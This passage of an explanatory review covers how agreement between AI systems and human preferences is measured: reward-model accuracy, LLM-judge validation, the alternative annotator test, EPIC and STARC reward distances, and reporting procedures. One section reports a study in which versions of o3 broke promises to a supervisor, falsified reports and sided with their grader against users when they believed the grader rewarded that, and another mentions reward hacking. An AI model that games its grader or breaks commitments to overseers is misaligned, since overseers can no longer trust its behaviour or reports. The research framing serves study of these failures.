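| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

The gaps for religion are the largest but not the most certain. When several small groups are compared, the highest and lowest agreement rates will differ by chance alone. If a reward model truly agreed with each of six groups 65% of the time, and each group supplied 400 choices, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would still average about 6 points. For one reward model, a 10.1-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant. For another, the evidence of a difference was much stronger for location than for religion, even though the gap was 7.3 points for location and 10.0 for religion.

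A more basic problem is that the groups judged different comparisons. People in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a group that asked about more divisive subjects, or received responses that were closer in quality, would have a lower agreement rate even if the reward model suited every group equally well. The results of Li, Fang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that reward models predict some groups' choices better than others', but weaker evidence that the models are biased towards those groups' values. Giving every group the same comparisons would help to show how much of the gap comes from differences in the prompts and responses.

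Accuracy is modest even when averaged across users. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM users and tested it on 278 others. The model predicted 64% of their choices, only about three percentage points more than a model with one fourteenth as many parameters. Disagreement between users may limit the score more than model size does, though inconsistent choices by the same user would also limit it.

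### When one person finds several ratings defensible

A single rater may also think a reply is toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most tests force the rater to pick one answer. The paper instead proposes a "response set", in which the rater marks every reasonable answer.

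Suppose 100 people judge a reply: 40 think only "toxic" is a reasonable label, 30 think only "acceptable" is, and 30 think both are. If everyone must pick one label and the last 30 split evenly, the result is 55 to 45 for "toxic". Now suppose an LLM judge, asked many times, rates the same labels as reasonable in the same proportions, but always picks "acceptable" when it rates both as reasonable. When forced to choose, it picks "acceptable" 60% of the time. The majority labels differ even though the people and the judge rated each label as reasonable equally often.

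Conversely, a judge that never marks both answers and splits 55 to 45 matches people's forced choices exactly. But it marks "toxic" as reasonable 55% of the time, while 70% of people do. If a website removes any reply when at least 60% of ratings mark "toxic" as reasonable, it would remove this reply based on people's ratings but keep it based on the judge's.

The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend compares how often people and the judge mark each answer as reasonable. It squares the difference for each answer, adds up the squares for each item, and averages these sums over all items. For this reply, the judge with the same response sets as people has an error of 0. The judge that matches people's forced choices has an error of (0.70 − 0.55)² + (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.045.

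*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares two ways of choosing an AI judge on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. Each judge rated every item ten times by forced choice, picking a single answer, and ten times with response sets, picking every answer it considered reasonable. The paper then checks whether the judge that agreed best with people also made the most similar decisions about what to remove. According to the final abstract, which covers nine language models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice on the toxicity task, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

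However, the researchers had no response sets from people. They constructed them from existing forced choices by assuming how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied this assumed probability over the range they had measured in the LLM judges, where estimates for fluency ran from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another. The experiments show that using forced choices to select a judge can lead to a poor one, but not how often this would happen with real raters.

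The proposed remedies take little extra work. An evaluator can add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. This is another reason not to discard ties. If forced choices already exist, the evaluator can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete data.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

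Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding whether a language model can do an annotator's job. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how well the model's answer matches the remaining annotators, and do the same for the annotator set aside.
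2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the cost of human work. The researchers use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
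4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass without being as good as the people it replaces. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than an expert on 9, the expert does better on 17, and they tie on 74. The model does at least as well as the expert on a share of 0.83, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 0.91. The model's share is lower, but by significantly less than the allowance of 0.2, so the model wins against that expert. If the result is the same for all three experts, it passes.

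The researchers tried six language models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but didn't beat any of the three experts. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one person in a panel with a language model and tests whether agreement within the panel drops. Language models passed in about half of the cases, and about 100 items were often enough for the test.

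The alternative annotator test has the same weakness as the majority label. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed options, a model gets a perfect score by always predicting the majority vote. Suppose the panel in the three-group example has one annotator from each group. A model that always follows the majority does better than C's annotator on the 30 questions where C stands alone, and never does worse. The test therefore rates that annotator as less reliable for holding a different view.

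Lopsided answers cause trouble here too. On one part of SummEval, 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, and the researchers acknowledge that a model would pass by always answering 5. They suggest giving rare answers more weight. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, they also suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups or to a single annotator who flags a problem. These options are sensible, but the evaluator who sets the weights also decides whose judgment counts most.

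### Four possible targets

An evaluator who wants to match the average person should choose the model in the three-group example that always follows the majority, because it agrees with a random person most often (86%). An evaluator who wants no group to fare badly should choose the model that sides with C on 10 questions, because its lowest agreement rate with any group is 80%, compared with 70% for the majority-following model. This second choice lowers average agreement by six percentage points, and the evaluator can't tell from the data alone whether the higher minimum justifies that drop.

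A model could instead try to match whoever is using it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this with a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the average gives everyone direct answers. If people also split 60 to 40 on formality and on length, and the three preferences are unrelated, only about 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

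Personalisation works well for matters of style, but a website needs one rule about which posts to remove, and satisfying a user's preferences may harm other people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a closer match to a group isn't always desirable, for example if the group holds racist views. They also warn that adapting to each group could create echo chambers.

The remaining target is the judgment people would reach after reflection. Someone who prefers a reply that names the wrong president would presumably change their mind after checking, and a model that matched the original choice would be repeating a mistake. But most datasets record only a first answer. An evaluator who wanted the reflective judgment would have to give people time, evidence and opposing arguments, then ask again. The evaluator would also have to decide which evidence to show and when people had reflected enough,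 and some people would still disagree afterward.

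## Does matching people's answers mean wanting the same things?

A model could match nearly all of people's answers and be dangerous on the rest, or match them for reasons that stop applying when its situation changes. Either could happen even if an evaluator had solved every problem described so far, with questions that fairly sample real use, a score that corrects for chance, and a consensus on whose answers count.

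### Mismatches with different costs

An agreement rate treats all mismatches as equally bad. Expected loss adds up what they cost. Let $p_i$ be the share of requests that are of kind i, $e_i$ how often the model does something people don't want on that kind, and $\ell_i$ the cost when it does:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i \, e_i \, \ell_i$$

If every cost is 1, this is simply 1 minus the agreement rate.

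In an invented example, two assistants each handle 1,000 requests. Most of their mismatches with people's preferences are trivial, such as an email that is too formal, and have a harm score of 1. Assistant A also deletes a company's customer records once, which has a harm score of 1,000.

| | Trivial mismatches | Disasters | Agreement rate | Loss per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 9 | 1 | 99% | 1.009 |
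| Assistant B | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0.050 |

Assistant A agrees with people more often, but its loss is 20 times as high. It remains the worse choice as long as losing the records does more harm than 41 badly worded emails. People disagree about how harmful each mistake is, but an evaluator often needs only a rough estimate to choose between two models.

Kappa and the other indices don't help here because they also use only counts of answers. A random test can also easily miss rare disasters. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random test of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. An evaluator can add dangerous requests on purpose, but must then use their real frequency for $p_i$, not their share of the test.

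### Picking the best of many responses

The position of a reward model's errors in the ranking also matters. Errors at the top do the most damage because the two main ways developers use reward models both favor high-scoring responses. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

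A set of 100 responses to one prompt contains 4,950 pairs. If a reward model ranks the worst response first and the other 99 in the correct order, it gets only 99 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 98%, but using it to select the best response would return the worst one. A reward model that ranks the best response first and the other 99 in reverse order would select the right response, even though its accuracy is only 2%.

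Real errors are seldom this perverse. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses from the same chatbot, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, which is strong evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results. However, most of the tasks were mathematics, coding, factual questions and the like, and most benchmark items also have one correct response, so the result concerns recognising correct answers more than sharing people's preferences.

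Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of how well reinforcement learning worked. The same researchers trained a chatbot, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 54.1 before training. It rose to about 60 with any suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on *RewardBench 2*, so a difference of almost 19 points in accuracy hardly mattered. Reward models built from a different starting model than the chatbot's did much worse, including some with top scores on *RewardBench 2*. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

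### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the chatbot's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the chatbot is likely to write, training has little to work with. They measure this with the reward variance, where y and y′ are two responses that the chatbot writes independently to the same prompt:

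$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two responses. A model that scores the better response 0.501 and the worse one 0.500 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified kind of language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest.

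They then tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. Collecting human judgments would have been expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people. They trained five reward models on its judgments, using different mixes of the chatbot's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. For a sixth, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings. The table shows four of the six:

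| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the chatbot's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and unhelpful.

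The reward model's accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the chatbot's responses eventually stop improving and can get worse, because it learns to write responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one differed from chatbot to chatbot. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone can't show this.

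Some ranking errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that often writes mediocre responses and very rarely an excellent one. If the mediocre response is correctly scored 0.8 and the excellent one 1, training can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time because it comes up much more often. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 gets the chatbot to the excellent one sooner.

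Shang and colleagues therefore designed versions of accuracy that discount errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM in place of people. The new measures usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative.

Other results are mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that these scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, though a higher score didn't always produce a better chatbot. Its smallest reward model tended to reward longer responses. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict both best-of-N and reinforcement learning results significantly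 better than other benchmarks. Accuracy seems much more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on a chatbot. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges that explain their choices before making them. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, Qwen3-14B chose correctly 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%, and they were within a point of each other on two more benchmarks. *R-Align* then used each judge to train the same chatbot. The chatbot's scores from the judge rose steadily in both cases, but its results on outside benchmarks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

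The judges differed in their reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge chooses the better response, which is sympathetic, but explains that its bulleted list is easy to read. Lai and colleagues call a correct choice made for the wrong reason spurious correctness. A chatbot trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's were spurious.

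Across the judges they used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbot's results, depending on the benchmark. When they counted a choice as correct only if its reasons were also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. This contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons still appears to help, but accuracy looks much more useful than it does with RRM-32B included. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the stricter measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

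A judge's stated reason may also not be what determined its choice. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, inferred judges' priorities from their choices instead. They had 21 LLM judges choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs, and separately say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

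$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_k$ records which response the judge picks as having more of attribute k, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute in the judge's choices, and b is a constant.

The judges often saw the same differences but gave them different weights. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Each judge's weights were stable, but the average correlation between judges' weights was only 0.61.

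Two judges can also make the same choices while giving different weight to the same qualities. Suppose one cares mainly about correctness and the other mainly about detail. If the more detailed response is also the more correct one in 90% of the test pairs, the judges agree 90% of the time, even though they disagree whenever a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one. Training a chatbot to satisfy the second judge could make long wrong answers much more common.

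Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in one dataset, Nectar, and to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favours length would look closer to people's preferences on a test like Nectar. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of its four judges had a length bias, and likewise warns that accuracy can hide such biases.

The 85.9% probably overstates how similarly judges assess responses, because it excludes comparisons on which a judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed, much as MT-Bench's headline figure excludes ties. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, so some of their disagreement is about facts. The evidence from people is even more limited, since it comes from seven people judging only 23 hand-picked cases. They agreed on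 62% of overall choices and 92% of attribute comparisons.

### Matching answers to please a grader

A model may match people's answers because matching earns a high score, much as a government may vote with an ally in return for aid. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that shares the developer's aims behave identically, so no agreement rate measured under those conditions can tell them apart.

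Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what a grader and OpenAI's leadership want. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because models may recognise that as a test.

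Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
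| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who saw only the late version's 9% would conclude that it keeps its promises 91% of the time and is more honest than the early version. The other condition suggests that much of this honesty depended on the grader.

The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify a report and on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

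To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, each to please a different group: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. They then tested whether the method could identify which was which. It mostly could, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to the method.

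This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run, at least on tasks like these. It is weaker evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, because the run included no safety training.

### Comparing whole reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of agreement that ends when circumstances change. A user prefers place A to B and B to C. A robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is open, the robot always goes where the user wants. If A closes, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the full rankings would have revealed the problem before A closed.

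In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to every step, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Comparing two reward functions by their numbers would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the numbers very different but doesn't change any decision. Two functions with tiny rewards can have almost equal numbers and still favour opposite policies.

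Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), treats two reward functions as equivalent if

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state}), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

The factor λ changes the scale. The discount γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function Φ gives each state a bonus that the robot gains on entering and loses on leaving. With γ = 1, the robot might earn 5 extra points for entering the kitchen and lose them when it leaves. The bonuses cancel over a round trip, so they don't change which policy is best.

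EPIC has two stages. It first removes the effect of any such bonuses. Let m(x) be the average reward for a random action in state x that leads to a random next state, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of m over random states. The adjusted reward for a step is

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen range of steps, and converts it to a distance:

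$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

The distance limits how much harm can come from optimising the wrong function. Regret is the reward lost, by the standard of $R_A$, when a robot follows the best policy for $R_B$ instead. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D$$

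where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the rewards and K is larger when the chosen steps cover the robot's actual behaviour poorly.

The guarantee holds even in new environments, provided the chosen steps cover what happens there, but it can be very loose. In a world with ten states and four actions, rewards of 1 or −1, γ = 0.9 and steps drawn evenly, K can be as high as 400. At a distance of 0.01, the limit on regret is then 640, although no policy could lose more than 20. The distance would have to be below about 0.0003 for the limit to fall below 20.

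*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures with stronger guarantees. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, treats two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment, which is close to the ordinary idea of wanting the same things. It ignores one kind of difference that EPIC counts. If a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, STARC treats a reward of 10 points for a win as equivalent to a reward of 1 point whatever happens, because the average is the same. EPIC treats these as different because the odds might change in another environment.

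A small STARC distance between two reward functions guarantees that optimising one can't do much damage as measured by the other, and a large distance guarantees that it can. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither guarantee under their definition of regret, which covers all policies, not only the best ones.

These measures avoid several problems with agreement rates. A disaster has a large negative reward, so it counts for more than a badly worded email. The guarantees apply to the policies that optimisation produces, while Skalse and colleagues point out that test-set accuracy covers only situations like those in the test. The robot's wrong ranking of B and C also counts, even before A closes.

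EPIC still depends on which steps the evaluator chooses, and a few extreme rewards can dominate its correlation, as extreme values can with people's moral ratings. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage also scores steps made by randomly combining states, including steps that could never happen. A learned reward function has no training data for impossible steps, so its scores for them may be badly wrong.

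EPIC and STARC are hard to use on people mainly because nobody has a person's reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within a distance ε of the true function, a model's distance from the true function is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. But measuring ε requires the true function too. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar ones. That is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

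Collecting more human comparisons of the usual kind wouldn't solve this, because they show little about how much is at stake. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores depends only on how consistently people choose one response over the other. The gap is 4.6 points whether 99% of people prefer the correctly spelled of two emails or 99% prefer a response that doesn't recommend a poisonous mushroom.

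## How should shared preferences be measured and reported?

Suppose hundreds of people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what a chatbot should do. On 800 consensus questions, 98% of people give the same answer, and on the other 200, which are contested, 66% do. The majority says yes to half the questions of each kind. Two models, A and B, answer the same questions, and each matches the majority on 900 of them, or 90%.

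The first check is for base rates. The majority says yes to exactly half the items, so the scores don't depend on one answer being common. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50 for any model, and kappa is 0.80 for both models, which means kappa doesn't distinguish them.

Sorting the items by how much people agree does. The last column of this table compares each person with the majority of the others. The brackets give 95% intervals, which show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar questions:

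| Items | Model A | Model B | Held-out person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 90.0% (88.0–91.7) | 90.0% (88.0–91.7) | 91.6% |
| 800 consensus | 99.5% (98.7–99.8) | 95.0% (93.3–96.3) | 98.0% |
| 200 contested | 52% (45–59) | 70% (63–76) | 66% |

On contested items, A does no better than a coin toss, while B does about as well as a person. B's four-point lead over the held-out person could easily be noise. On consensus items, B gives 40 answers that nearly everyone rejects, compared with 4 for A and 16 for a typical person.

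The same split is useful on real data. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that its LLM judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and that people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. Two people labelled each of 90 responses, and the percentages imply that they agreed on 80 and disagreed on ten. Comparing the judge with each person gives 180 comparisons, of which 156 were matches. Ten of those matches came from the responses on which people disagreed, because the judge necessarily matched one person on each. The other 146 came from the 80 on which people agreed, so the judge matched both people on 73 of these and contradicted both on seven. Those seven responses are the most worth reading, but they can't be identified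 from the overall figures.

### Why neither model is simply closer to people

A scores 4.5 points higher than B on consensus items and 18 points lower on contested ones, so they tie overall only because exactly a fifth of the test items are contested. If 5% of real requests were contested, A would lead 97.1% to 93.8%. If half were contested, B would lead 82.5% to 75.8%.

The tie between A and B also depends on using the majority as the target. If the target is one randomly chosen person, A agrees 88.1% of the time and B 85.8%, while two people agree with each other 87.9% of the time. B scores lower because it disagrees with almost everyone when it departs from a consensus, and still disagrees with a third of people when it sides with a 66% majority.

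Stakes can break the tie too. If a mismatch on a contested item costs 1 and one on a consensus item costs c, the total losses are

$$L_A = 96 + 4c, \qquad L_B = 60 + 40c$$

A and B have equal losses at c = 1. If departing from a consensus is ten times as bad (c = 10), A's loss is 136 and B's is 460. But c averages over departures of different severity. B's 40 departures might all concern the wording of emails, while one of A's four might be advice to take a lethal dose of a medicine. An evaluator can read all 44 departures in about an hour, and should do so before choosing any weights.

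Some indices have weights built in. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a weighted kappa for verdicts with a natural order, which penalises a judge more for choosing the opposite verdict than for choosing a neighbouring one. This weighting helps with rating scales but not with yes-or-no questions. The distance between two answers is also a poor guide to the harm from confusing them.

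An ideal-point estimate adds a chatbot's position on a scale along which people differ. Suppose the contested items divide people by how cautious they want the chatbot to be, and the majority takes the cautious side on 100 items and the permissive side on the other 100. A matches the majority on 52 of each hundred, so it gives 100 cautious answers (52 + 48). B matches it on 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, so it gives 120 (80 + 40). If every contested item has a discrimination of 1, and the thresholds are −0.78 for the first hundred and 0.78 for the second, A's position is 0, the same as the average person's, and B's is about 0.5, or half a standard deviation towards caution. The consensus items hardly affect these positions as long as the few dissenters come from both sides.

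B's ideal point is informative because it shows which way B leans, which an agreement rate can't. A's is close to meaningless because A's answers fit it poorly. A person at 0 would match the majority on about 69% of the contested items, but A matches it on 52%. The estimate doesn't reflect this because, when all items have the same discrimination, it depends only on how many cautious answers a model gives, not on which questions it gives them to. Anyone who reports an ideal point should therefore also report how well the answers fit it.

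### Human-Ceiling Agreement

He and colleagues, whose experiments with held-out raters an earlier section described, propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) for cases where an evaluator needs a single score. It uses three average distances for each item i. $C_i$ is the distance between two people's ratings, and $D_i$ is the distance between the judge's rating and people's. $R_i$ is the distance that a random scorer would have from people if it ignored the item and drew ratings as often as people use them overall. Then

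$$w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i), \qquad \text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - C_i)}$$

A score of 0 means the judge is as far from people as the random scorer, and 1 means it is as close to them as they are to one another. The weight $w_i$ is large when people agree. If all five ratings on a scale are equally common, an item that three people rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0 because those people are further apart than random ratings would be.

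For yes-or-no questions, the distance is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. The invented dataset then gives:

| | People, C | Random scorer, R | Weight | Model A, D | Model B, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus items | 0.039 | 0.50 | 0.461 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Contested items | 0.449 | 0.50 | 0.051 | 0.494 | 0.436 |

HCA is 1.03 for A and 0.94 for B. This breaks the tie in A's favour, but the contested items carry less than 3% of the weight even though they make up 20% of the test. If A had disagreed with the majority on all 200 contested items, its HCA would have dropped only to 1.02.

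He et al. want contested items to count for less because they see disagreement between raters partly as noise. In their data on how well commit messages explain code changes, contested messages made up half of the items but 17% of the weight. Giving contested items less weight is reasonable when ratings are meant to measure quality. It is much less reasonable when people disagree because they want different things, since a score for shared preferences should then include the questions on which preferences differ.

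HCA also does not weight disagreements by their stakes. One more departure from a consensus would lower A's score by about 0.003, whether the question concerned the wording of an email or a lethal dose.

He and colleagues point out that a model can score above 1 without judging better than people. In the invented dataset, a model that always sided with the majority would score 1.05 because the majority's answer is closer to most people than another person's answer is. To flag data on which scores are unreliable, they divide the average weight by the average distance between people. This ratio was only 0.19 on their readability benchmark, where one judging system scored 1.13, and they warn against reading that score as superior judgment. In the invented dataset the ratio is 3.1, so it would not flag the data, even though the score leaves out most of what people disagree about.

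### Norman and colleagues' protocol

Norman and colleagues, who compared 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the agreement rate, and treat it as the headline figure.
2. Show each pair of responses in both orders, and report position bias, which is how far the share of wins for the first position is from one half.
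3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, without letting it reuse stored answers.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correct answers.
5. If its verdicts are almost the same every time (a test–retest reliability above 0.95), make sure position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The last check is included because a judge can be consistent for a bad reason. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, meaning it chose the option in one position about 69% of the time.

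A judge's measured position bias can be zero even when its verdicts depend on the order of the responses. If a judge always picked the first response on half of the pairs and the second on the other half, its position bias would be zero, but swapping the responses would change every verdict. The share of verdicts that change after a swap would reveal this. Norman and colleagues measured that share but left it out of the protocol. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had a modest position bias of 0.057, the share was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench.

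On the invented dataset, the first check gives 0.80 for both models. The second would need a small change to the prompt, such as swapping the order of "yes" and "no". The third would be useful for model A, whose 52% could mean either that it guesses or that it has firm views unrelated to the majority's. If its answers to contested questions changed from run to run, guessing would be the better explanation.

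The fourth check comes closest to separating the models, but only if one benchmark happened to contain mostly consensus items and the other mostly contested ones. The protocol doesn't require evaluators to sort items by human agreement, compare the judge with a held-out person, say whose preferences count, or consider how serious the judge's mistakes are. It mainly catches unstable judges, and a judge that passes can still be as different from people as A or B.

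### A reporting procedure

The steps below combine these proposals with lessons from the UN debate. Research on AI evaluation directly supports some of them, while others are inferences from UN voting.

1. **State whose preferences the score is about.** This has published support. *AltRA-Test*, a test for replacing human raters, examined judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe, from annotators in 13 demographic groups. Four models passed when the paper pooled all the annotators. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

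2. **Define the population of cases and sample from it.** The population might be all requests to a chatbot in one month, or all requests for medical advice. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, provide the statistical basis. They distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. If model A always gives the same answers, its score on these 1,000 items is exactly 90%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate for similar questions, it is 90% give or take two points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from the US standards agency that published the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in the first sense but not in the second. These intervals assume that the questions are a fair sample. The advice to draw them at random, so that nobody's agenda sets the mix, is an inference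 from the UN, where governments choose what comes to a vote.

3. **Include bridging items.** This is mostly an inference from UN voting, where Bailey and colleagues used the content of the agenda to compare states' positions across years. Educational testers have a similar method, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies it to AI benchmarks. There, the same models answer every set of questions, which puts all the sets on one scale. But those tests measure ability, so they are only indirect support for using the method on preferences.

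4. **Collect several people's answers to each question, and report each stratum with its size, interval and human baseline.** He and colleagues' experiments are the main support for this. Their held-out comparison needs at least four raters per item, and the split-panel control needs six. Contested items also need a large enough sample. An interval of five points either way takes about 385 of them, and 200 give about seven. An evaluator can add more than a random sample would contain, then weight each stratum by its share of real cases.

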